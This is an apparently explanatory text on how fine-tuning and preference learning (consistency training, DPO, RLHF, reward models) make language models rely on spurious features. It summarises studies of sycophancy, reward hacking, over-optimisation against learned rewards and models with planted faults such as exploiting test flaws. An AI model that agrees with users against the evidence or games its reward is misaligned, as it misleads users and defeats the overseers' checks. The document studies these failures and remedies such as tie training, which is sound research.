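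Accuracy measures how much a pattern harms a model's answers, and that harm can be small even when the model relies heavily on the pattern. A model that adds a date to every answer may still answer correctly, so the second row is weak evidence of whether the models learned that habit. A model that always replies "no answer" gets most questions wrong. Larger size did not protect against this pattern in supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy fell from 47.2% to 7.0% for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 44.2% to 12.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

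DPO looks the most robust in the table, but the methods also differed in how much they trained the models. DPO made one pass through the data, while supervised fine-tuning made three with a learning rate nearly seven times as high. The DPO models may have kept their accuracy partly because they changed less.

### Training a model to agree with itself

After fine-tuning, developers sometimes use consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar outputs to related prompts or across repeated attempts. This method needs few human labels because the model's own outputs serve as targets, but it can also reward a model for consistently following a shortcut.

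Suppose a model gives the shortcut answer with probability $p$, and developers keep a response only if two independent attempts agree. The share of shortcut answers among the responses they keep is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

The share rises to 84% if $p$ is 0.7 and falls to 16% if $p$ is 0.3. Training on the kept responses would strengthen a habit that was already dominant and weaken one that wasn't.

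In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency methods on models with deliberately planted faults. One fault was a conventional spurious correlation in restaurant reviews, where reviews that mentioned "ambiance" had fairly high ratings in the training data and the test data reversed this pattern. Consistency training had no systematic effect, reducing the fault in about half of 173 runs. Of the two methods that train on matched prompts with and without a misleading cue, one raised the fault by an average of 9.5 percentage points and the other lowered it by 13.2, but each had only 20 runs, so chance could explain either result.

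Another fault, a form of sycophancy, did become stronger. In the training data for this case, users worked out the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asked whether they were right. They always were, so "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user says" fit the data equally well. Some models learned the second rule and then approved wrong answers. Consistency training reduced this fault in only 25% of 174 runs, and the method with the largest effect raised it by 18.8 points on average.

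Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy grows because it is a stable habit that persists when the prompt changes. Exploiting flaws in a test, another of the planted faults, took many different forms and usually became rarer. Part of the effect also comes from how the methods produce their training targets. Sycophancy did not increase in models that trained on their own most likely answers, but it rose by 7.8 points in models that revised their answers before training on them.

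The effect of consistency training also depended on the starting model. On average, it raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama but left it almost unchanged in the versions that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Earlier work had found that consistency training reduces sycophancy, but the models in that work were mostly not sycophantic to begin with.

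## Why learning from preferences keeps correlated features

Developers who want a language model to be helpful or tactful rarely have a correct answer to train on, so they collect comparisons instead. A person, or sometimes another model, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The preferred responses are often longer, better formatted or more agreeable, so these qualities can become spurious features without anyone deliberately adding them.

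### Learning from pairs

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of pairwise preferences, gives each response a score $r$. The chance that response A beats response B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, so a response that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time. Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fit their reward models this way.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It treats the change in the language model's own probabilities as the score. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the same probability for the model at the start. With $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, the loss on one comparison is

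$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls to 0.63. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change in the probabilities gives the same loss, so the model stays closer to where it began.

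To find out what this loss teaches, Moya and colleagues describe each response by a list of feature values $\phi$ and assume that its log-probability is a weighted sum of them, apart from a normalising term. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and $\tilde\theta$ the change in the weights since the start. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)$, which is logistic regression on differences. Its average gradient is

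$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(1-\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)\right)\Delta\phi\right]$$

Near the starting policy, $1-\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{4}$, with an error below 0.02 as long as $z$ lies between −1 and 1. Substituting this and setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

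If winners are longer on average, $\mu$ has a positive entry for length. The equation doesn't depend on the number of comparisons, so collecting more from the same source only makes the estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ more precise. An ordinary reward model satisfies the same equation, with $\beta = 1$ and starting weights of zero.

### Mean bias and leakage

With one core feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the solution for the spurious weight is

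$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}^2}$$

Moya and colleagues describe two ways the weight can become nonzero. Mean bias, the first term in the numerator, is present when winners have more of the spurious feature than losers do. Leakage, the second term, is present when the spurious difference is correlated with the core difference. Because of the minus sign, the two can offset each other.

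In this example, the features are scaled so that $\Sigma_{cc} = \Sigma_{ss} = 1$, the correlation between the differences is 0.6, and winners have a core advantage of $\mu_c = 0.5$. The table gives the weights in units of $2/\beta$.

| Winners' average surplus of the spurious feature, $\mu_s$ | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | −0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | −0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0 |
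| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

If winners have a surplus of 0.3 in the spurious feature, the core feature alone explains it (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), so the model gives the spurious feature zero weight. If the surplus is 0.4, winners have more of the spurious feature than their core advantage explains, so the model gives it a positive weight. If there is no surplus, the model gives it a negative weight.

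### Error that more comparisons cannot remove

A spurious weight does its damage when the correlation changes. Let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ assigns to the correct choices in deployment. Moya and colleagues compare $\hat\theta$, the weights learned from $n$ comparisons, with $\theta_Q$, the best weights for the deployment data. They split the shortfall at $\theta_{\text{train}}$, the weights that unlimited training data would give:

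$$J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}}) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

The bound on the estimation part shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, apart from a small contribution from the weight penalty. The shift part doesn't depend on $n$.

In the table row with $\mu_s = 0.4$, the policy favours winners by an average margin of 0.53, and the spurious feature contributes 0.125 of that. If winners in deployment have 0.4 less of that feature than losers, instead of 0.4 more, the margin drops to 0.28, no matter how many comparisons were used in training.

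The shift part measures more than harm, though. It compares a policy with the best policy for the deployment data, and that best policy may itself exploit the spurious feature in its new direction. A policy that ignored the feature entirely could therefore still do worse than the best one.

### When the two channels cancel

There is a natural case in which correlation does no harm. Take two responses that nobody has judged yet, and suppose that the differences between them are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both differences, so $\Sigma$ is the same whether the pair is in random order or in order of winner and loser. If the winner depends only on the core difference, then knowing who won adds nothing about the spurious difference beyond what the core difference already tells. For Gaussian variables that relation is a straight line, which gives

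$$\mu_s = \frac{\Sigma_{sc}}{\Sigma_{cc}}\,\mu_c$$

and so $\Sigma_{cc}\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\mu_c = 0$ exactly, at any strength of correlation. The result also holds for the full DPO loss, without the approximation near the start. It is the counterpart of the regression in which more data removes the spurious weight.

Moya and colleagues' main theorem is that if either channel is present, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero. A footnote defines this as "outside a set of measure zero", which means that values picked at random have zero probability of being exceptions. In the table, the only exception is $\mu_s = 0.3$. But annotators don't pick $\mu_s$ at random. If they judge only the core feature and the differences are Gaussian, they always produce the exceptional value.

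So the theorem shows that a model relies on the spurious feature once preferred responses have more (or less) of it than the core feature explains. This may happen because annotators respond to the spurious feature themselves, or because the model sees the core feature only through noise. The theorem does not show that clean labels lead to spurious reliance.

Length can also gain weight when the relation between quality and preference isn't a straight line. Suppose the better response always wins, the quality gap is either 0.2 or 1.4 with equal probability, and the winner is the longer response in 80% of pairs whatever the gap. If the longer response in each pair scores +1 for length and the shorter scores −1, winners average 0.6, but a straight-line fit to the quality gap accounts for only 0.38 of that 0.6. Length then gets a weight of 0.28 against 0.67 for quality (in units of $2/\beta$),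 although no judge looked at length. With much longer training, the weight on quality would keep growing and length would lose its share, as in the classification example with exceptions. Training that stops near the starting policy leaves length's share in place.

### How the experiments created their correlations

The appendix to the theorem describes three set-ups for linear models. In one, Moya and colleagues specified the mean and covariance of the differences directly. In another, the features were independent, and a simulated annotator responded to both the core and the spurious ones. The spurious features therefore affected the labels, contrary to the paper's assumption that preferences don't depend on them.

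The third is the cancelling case, where the features are correlated Gaussians and the annotator responds only to the core ones. The spurious weights rose early in training and then drifted down, but after 15,000 steps they were still larger than predicted. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to training leaving the region where their approximation holds. The cancellation suggests another explanation, that mean bias drives the first steps and the weights were still falling towards zero.

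In their neural-network experiment, each response has a hidden quality that determines the labels with some randomness. Ten core features copy this quality with noise, ten spurious features have a 0.9 correlation with it, and one more spurious feature, the shortcut, tracks it very closely. A fixed random network then mixes all the features together, so the trained network's inputs don't show which features are core. If the listed noise levels apply in the obvious way, the ten core features together measure quality with a typical error of about 0.3, compared with about 0.025 for the shortcut. Because the core features are noisier, the best predictor for the training data relies almost entirely on the shortcut.

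These networks' accuracy on the reversed test stayed near 25% as the number of comparisons grew from 2,000 to 128,000. If the test labels are as random as the training labels, a network that ranked every pair backwards would score about 28% and a perfect one about 72%. Accuracy near 25% would then mean that the networks followed the reversed features almost completely.

Moya and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with DPO on 5,000 comparisons from a hotel-booking task they invented. A hotel's true value depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven irrelevant fields, including building age, lobby size and number of employees, had a correlation of 0.99 with the true value. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when the correlation held, 74% when the irrelevant fields were unrelated to value, and 64% when the correlation was reversed.

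The labels in this task follow the true value exactly, so a model that combined price, distance and stars correctly would not need the lobby. But it would have to learn that calculation, whereas a large lobby indicates the result directly. The experiment used only one training-set size, so it shows that the model relies on the lobby but not whether more comparisons would reduce that reliance. Apart from the linear models, only the neural-network experiment tests this.

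### Tie training

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the loss function unchanged. Developers add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and pick the winner of each pair by a coin flip. Because the winner is random, ties add nothing to $\mu$, but they add to $\Sigma_{ss}$, which increases the penalty on a spurious weight.

Suppose the model favours the longer of two tied responses by a margin of 2. If the coin flip also favours the longer one, the model barely changes, because it already gave that outcome a probability of 88%. If the flip favours the shorter one, the update is more than seven times as large, in the opposite direction. On average, the margin shrinks until it reaches zero.

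Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary comparisons in the mixture, $\lambda_0$ the second moment of the spurious differences in those comparisons, and $\sigma^2$ the second moment in the ties. If both are the same for every spurious feature and the features don't interact, the spurious weights shrink at least to the fraction

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2}$$

of their former size. With 30% ties and $\sigma^2 = 5\lambda_0$, the fraction is 0.32. In the two-feature example with $\mu_s = 0.4$, the same ties cut the spurious weight from 0.16 to 0.04 and raise the core weight from 0.41 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it would have if the spurious feature didn't exist. The general proof needs an extra stability condition, because with several spurious features a badly designed set of ties could in principle increase the reliance.

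In the neural-network test, using ties for a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy under reversal from about 25% to about 70%. The ties had little effect in small training sets, where estimation error dominated. In the hotel test, ties were added to the 5,000 ordinary comparisons and made up 30% of the mixture.

| Added to the hotel comparisons | Correlation holds | Correlation absent | Correlation reversed |
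|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Ties with irrelevant fields set from value as usual | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Ties with the largest possible contrast in those fields | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The tie-trained models had more data, which might have helped by itself. But models trained on high-contrast ties did ten points better under reversal than models trained on the same number of the other kind. The first 10% of ties accounted for about half of the gain from using a mixture that was half ties.

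### Objections to tie training

Training on ties helps simply by weakening the correlation in the dataset, as anyone would expect, but ties have a practical advantage over hand-made counterexamples. A developer has to identify a spurious feature before writing a good response that lacks it. Varied ties reduce reliance on any feature that happens to differ within the pairs, including features nobody has thought of. Annotators can supply ties by marking two responses as equally good.

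A more serious objection is that the judges may themselves be misled. Suppose annotators score a response as $c + b\,s$, where $c$ is its quality and $s$ is how flattering it is. They will rate a good plain answer and a worse flattering one equally when the flattery makes up for the difference in quality. Training a model to score the two answers in such pairs equally pulls its weights towards $\tilde\theta_s = b\,\tilde\theta_c$, which reproduces the annotators' bias. If careful judges choose the ties, the method can move a model from hasty judgements towards careful ones, but it cannot correct errors that those judges miss.

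A judge with even a slight preference for longer responses is most likely to act on it when two responses are nearly equal in quality. A coin flip between them would not favor length. Training on the judge's pick instead would preserve some information about quality, but the picks would tend to be the longer responses, so training on them could strengthen the bias.

### Choosing the ties

Building good ties takes work, and many of them do little. In October, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, worked out how much each tie reduces reliance on spurious features. They first train a model on the ordinary comparisons and measure $m$, the margin by which it favours one of the two tied responses. A tie with $m = 0$ teaches nothing, because the model is already indifferent. Under a Gaussian assumption about the pool of ties, the expected benefit of adding one is proportional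 to

$$m\tanh(m/2)$$

which makes a tie with a margin of 2 about 76 times as useful as one with a margin of 0.2. The rule is to add the ties with the largest margins, and it requires only running the model on each pair. A costlier rule also estimates whether each tie pushes the weights in a helpful direction.

They tested the rules on a new version of the hotel task and on pairs of safe and unsafe answers in which the safe one usually contained more blue-diamond emojis. Choosing 500 ties by margin from a pool of 2,000 gave 92.1% accuracy on hotels when the correlation was reversed, compared with 74.6% for choosing them at random. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The more demanding rule did about as well on hotels and somewhat worse on emojis.

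The new hotel task also shows more clearly where the correlation comes from. A hotel's true value includes a random amount not in its description, and the seven irrelevant fields usually vary with the total value. So even a model that used price, distance and stars perfectly could predict better by also using an irrelevant field, such as the one about the lobby.

High accuracy under reversal can be misleading, because ties might teach a model to prefer shabby lobbies. Moya and colleagues therefore also tested on hotels with random irrelevant fields, where a preference in either direction only adds noise. Choosing by margin still did better, with 92.9% accuracy against 85.7%. They also measured reliance on the irrelevant fields directly, by changing only those fields and recording how much the model's margin changed.

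Adding ties late improved accuracy but did not make the model less reliant on the lobby by the direct measure. When the researchers took a model already trained on the ordinary comparisons and continued its training with all 2,000 ties, its accuracy on hotels with random fields rose to 86.9%, but the average squared movement of the margin also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. A model trained from the start on the same mixture reached 95.8% accuracy, with an average squared movement of 0.48. Accuracy alone would have suggested that both models had become less reliant on the lobby.

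In a single run, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a larger model from another family, relied more on the irrelevant hotel fields than the Llama model did. It scored 27.2% under reversal with 500 random ties, and choosing the ties by margin raised this to 62.6%. One run isn't enough to separate the effect of size from that of model family, but the extra parameters did not eliminate this reliance.

### Biases in real reward models

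In all of these experiments, researchers planted the spurious features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured what reward models learn from natural data, testing five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions contained artifacts of rewriting. Three people compared the two versions in each of 100 pairs per feature. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons.

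Across the five features, the reward models' rankings differed from those of the majority of human judges on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was more than half for jargon and vagueness, because the models scored the exaggerated version higher much more often than people preferred it, and it was also substantial for length. For lists it was only about 15%, because people favoured them about as much as the models did.

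People chose the flattering response in about half of the pairs, and the reward models chose it no more often than people did. Large language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. Developers use such judges to label comparisons as well as to evaluate models, so a judge's preferences can enter the next model's training data.

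The training data was much less skewed. When only one of two responses used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify small skews in their data.

Part of this amplification may come from how the test counts preferences. A Bradley–Terry model that learned only the 54.4% rate would give jargon a modest bonus of $\ln(0.544/0.456) = 0.18$ points, which accurately reflects its data. If two responses were otherwise identical, that bonus would decide the comparison every time, and the test would record a 100% preference for jargon. The disagreement with people is still real, though. On the controlled pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a reward model.

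To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues exaggerated a feature in responses that annotators had rejected, then fine-tuned the reward models to score the original winners higher than these altered responses. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, while their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The models had not overvalued either feature, and the new examples trained them to penalize both too much. Training on ties carries less of this risk, because it only pushes a model toward scoring the two responses equally.

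### When people want different things

Comparisons can also mislead when every annotator judges honestly, because people ask for different things and the model doesn't see why. Suppose beginners prefer the longer of two answers to a programming question 80% of the time and experts 30% of the time. If beginners write 90% of the programming questions in the training data, the longer answer wins

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 75\%$$

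of the comparisons. Among users of whom only 30% are beginners, it would win 45%. A reward model that learned "programming questions deserve long answers" would then favour the wrong response for the typical user.

The user's aim is a hidden common cause, like the weather in the example of shorts and ice cream. It affects both what people ask and which answer they choose. More comparisons from the same people would only confirm the 75%. Ties wouldn't help either, since a long and a short answer that are equally good for a beginner may not be equally good for an expert. Information about the aim would help, such as earlier messages from the same user. So would comparisons in which people judge answers to questions that someone else wrote. If developers assign those questions at random, the topic is no longer correlated with who is judging, so the model can't learn the beginners' taste as a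 property of programming questions.

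## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward

Training a language model (the policy) against a reward model's score makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly only because the reward model misjudges them. Searching harder for high scores turns up more of these errors, as with the camera drone that ended up over open water. Adding examples, by contrast, tends to average errors out.

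Suppose the score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The highest-scoring of four answers has an average score of 1.46, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 has an average score of 5.45. In both cases, on average, half the score is quality and half is error. Searching through more answers therefore does find better ones, but quality rises only half as much as the score.

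Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that errors of this kind slow the gain in quality but cannot reverse it. A reversal requires something else, such as a correlation that doesn't hold outside the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons people made, a reward model may learn that length is good without limit. The policy can then write answers longer than any in those comparisons, and the extra words raise the score without improving the answers.

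### The amplification rule

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward:

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_0\left[e^{k\,r}\right]}$$

Here $k$ is the optimisation pressure, which is larger when the penalty is weaker. (It equals $1/\beta$ in DPO.) Let $g$ be 1 for answers that have some feature and 0 for the rest. The share of answers with the feature is then

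$$p_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0\left[g\,e^{kr}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_0\left[e^{kr}\right]}$$

and differentiating with respect to $k$ gives

$$\frac{dp_k}{dk} = \mathbb{E}_k[g\,r] - \mathbb{E}_k[g]\,\mathbb{E}_k[r] = \text{Cov}_k(g, r) = p_k(1-p_k)\left(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0\right)$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the current average rewards of answers with and without the feature. A feature therefore spreads whenever it is correlated with reward, even if it contributes nothing to quality. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an equivalent result for the total change and apply it to sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user against the evidence.

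If agreeing answers score 0.2 higher than correcting ones and the two groups are otherwise alike, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of $e^{0.2k}$.

| Pressure $k$ | Agreement, starting at 50% | Agreement, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

In a Bradley–Terry reward model, a gap of 0.2 means that raters chose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. At $k = 1$, the policy in the middle column agrees about as often as the raters favoured agreement. At $k = 10$, which corresponds to $\beta = 0.1$ in DPO, the policy usually agrees, even though raters preferred agreement only slightly. The last column shows that knowledge protects a model at first, because optimisation has little agreement to amplify when the policy almost never agrees with a mistake. Enough optimisation pressure overcomes this protection too.

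Average rewards can mislead when a few answers score very high. Suppose half of a policy's answers correct the user and score 0, while the other half agree with the user. Of the agreeing answers, 99% score −0.1, but 1% are charming enough to score 2. Agreement has the lower average reward, and its share falls to 49% at $k = 1$, so a test under such light pressure would suggest that training reduces sycophancy. But the share rises to 58% at $k = 2$ and to over 99% at $k = 5$, where nearly all the agreeing answers are the charming kind.

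Shapira and colleagues also derive when raters' preferences create the gap in the first place. Take every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, weighted by how often the starting policy produces them, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}\right]$$

If the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, agreement has the higher average reward if and only if $B(x)$ is positive. If it can't, agreement is guaranteed the higher average reward only when $B(x)$ exceeds an allowance for the model's error. $B(x)$ can be negative even when raters favour agreement in most pairs. For example, if they prefer agreement by 55% to 45% in nine pairs out of ten but prefer the correction by 95% to 5% in the tenth, $B(x)$ is about −0.11, and light optimisation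 reduces agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large samples made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the rule predicts. Whether optimisation increases sycophancy overall therefore depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the score gaps. One model they tested was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before.

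Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers when the user is wrong:

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{kr}$ over the starting policy's agreeing and correcting answers. With a constant gap of 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 at any pressure and the share stays at 50%. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, this gives the one closest to the ordinary result of training.

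The penalty stops sycophancy from growing but does not remove what the starting policy already had. In the example with the charming answers, it would bring agreement back to 50% at $k = 5$, but almost all the agreeing answers would still be charming. The penalty also requires a detector that can identify when a user is mistaken and when an answer agrees with them, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the correction. They suggest using a single average penalty in practice because calculating one for each prompt would take too much computation.

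### When true reward starts to fall

Measuring true reward under heavy optimisation would take an enormous number of human judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treating its "gold" score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and recorded the gold score.

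They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, the average log-ratio of the new probability of an answer to the old one. Taking the best of $n$ samples gives a divergence of about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

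where $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO.) They had chosen the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. Its peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ with a height of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both. Beyond the peak the reward model's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, which is called over-optimisation.

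| What increased | Effect on the gold score |
|---|---|
| Size of the reward model | Smaller $\beta$, so a later and higher peak |
| Number of comparisons | Little gain below about 2,000, then higher scores and less over-optimisation |
| Passes over the same comparisons, from one to four | No change |
| Size of the policy, from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters | Better start, smaller gain, peak at nearly the same divergence |

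Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A penalty on KL divergence worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also calculate that, if the coefficients stay the same, splitting the distance $d$ into $m$ rounds, with new comparisons and a retrained reward model in each, adds $\beta d\ln m$ to the final score. New comparisons of the policy's current answers can include the overlong answers that the original data lacked.

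These experiments leave out human bias. The gold model labelled every comparison according to its own score, which the experiment treated as the truth, so a larger dataset could only bring the smaller models closer to that truth. Extra comparisons from biased raters may not do the same.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence from the starting model, but it did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and those held closer to their starting point, exaggerated length more. This fits simplicity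 bias, since length is easy to learn.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much pressure a given number of comparisons can support. With $M$ comparisons and a permitted divergence of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

Raising $K$ well beyond $\ln M$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about a quarter. In the tests, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from labels supplied by a 70-billion-parameter model. The formula explained at least 97% of the variation in peak reward when the labels were noise-free. For the smallest reward model, plain $\ln M$ fitted about as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. The theory also assumes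 that each answer's quality is independent of every other's. It therefore describes the loss in reward from having too little information, not the effect of a feature such as length that causes the reward model to misjudge many answers at once.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that more capable policies find a reward model's errors faster and turn small flaws in the reward into systematic ones. Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes does not support this, since both policies over-optimised by almost the same amount. But they compared only two sizes, and they expected their results to break down once policies can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

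### Averaging several reward models

If each reward model makes its own mistakes, averaging several should cancel many of them. Suppose the errors of $m$ reward models have variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another. The variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, averaging five models cuts the variance to 60% of a single model's, and adding more models can't cut it below 50%. If every model scores agreeing answers 0.2 too high, the average does too, and at $k = 10$ the policy in the table above still agrees 88% of the time.

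Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that a policy optimised against one reward model did not necessarily score higher on another trained on the same data, so some errors differed between models. Ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation, and they worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when only the fine-tuning seed differed, presumably because separately pretrained models shared fewer errors. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted in every ensemble because all of its members made similar errors.

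*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the errors in a large ensemble of learned rewards cancel, the policy converges to the one that the true reward would produce, but when the errors share a bias, it converges to the policy for the biased reward. Adding members to an ensemble therefore doesn't remove a bias they share, just as adding examples from a single source doesn't remove that source's bias.

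### Does sycophancy grow with capability?

Sycophancy is a good test of whether scale removes a spurious feature, because a more capable model should be better both at finding the right answer and at inferring what the user wants to hear. Early evidence suggested that the second effect is stronger. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked Google's PaLM models about politics, philosophy and language research after a user had stated a view. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of tasks with good answers, raised it by 26.0% in the smallest model.

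These questions had no correct answers, so repeating the user's view did not contradict any evidence. Amplification cannot explain the base models' trend, because they had never been optimised against a reward. Wei, Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at identifying which option matches the user's opinion.

The researchers also tested false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. With no opinion in the prompt, all but the smallest instruction-tuned model rejected nearly every false sum, but models of every size tended to agree with one once a user endorsed it. Fine-tuning on claims whose truth was independent of the user's opinion restored almost perfect accuracy in the larger models. This worked only after the researchers removed claims that the model could not classify correctly on its own. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the user's errors look random to it,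 so those examples can't teach it when to disagree.

Later measurements suggested the opposite. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in conversations where a user pushed back for up to five turns. The table shows the average number of turns for which some of the chat models held out.

| Model | Assigned side in a debate | Stereotype in a question | False premise in a question |
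|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 3.65 | 1.14 | 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.44 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 4.85 | 1.39 | 1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.16 | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 4.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 |

Larger models and models trained to reason before answering held out longer. The debate column exaggerates this trend because the researchers had told the models which side to defend, so a model could do well by following instructions rather than by respecting evidence. On false premises, which come closest to sycophancy in the strict sense, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model held out for less than half a turn longer than the smallest one. When the researchers asked directly about premises that models had let pass, the models identified 51% to 75% of them as false,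 so many of these failures were not due to ignorance.

Hong and colleagues conclude that training to match human preferences increases sycophancy. In the Qwen and Llama families, the base models did resist stereotypes longer than the chat models, but Gemma showed the opposite, and the results on false premises showed no clear pattern.

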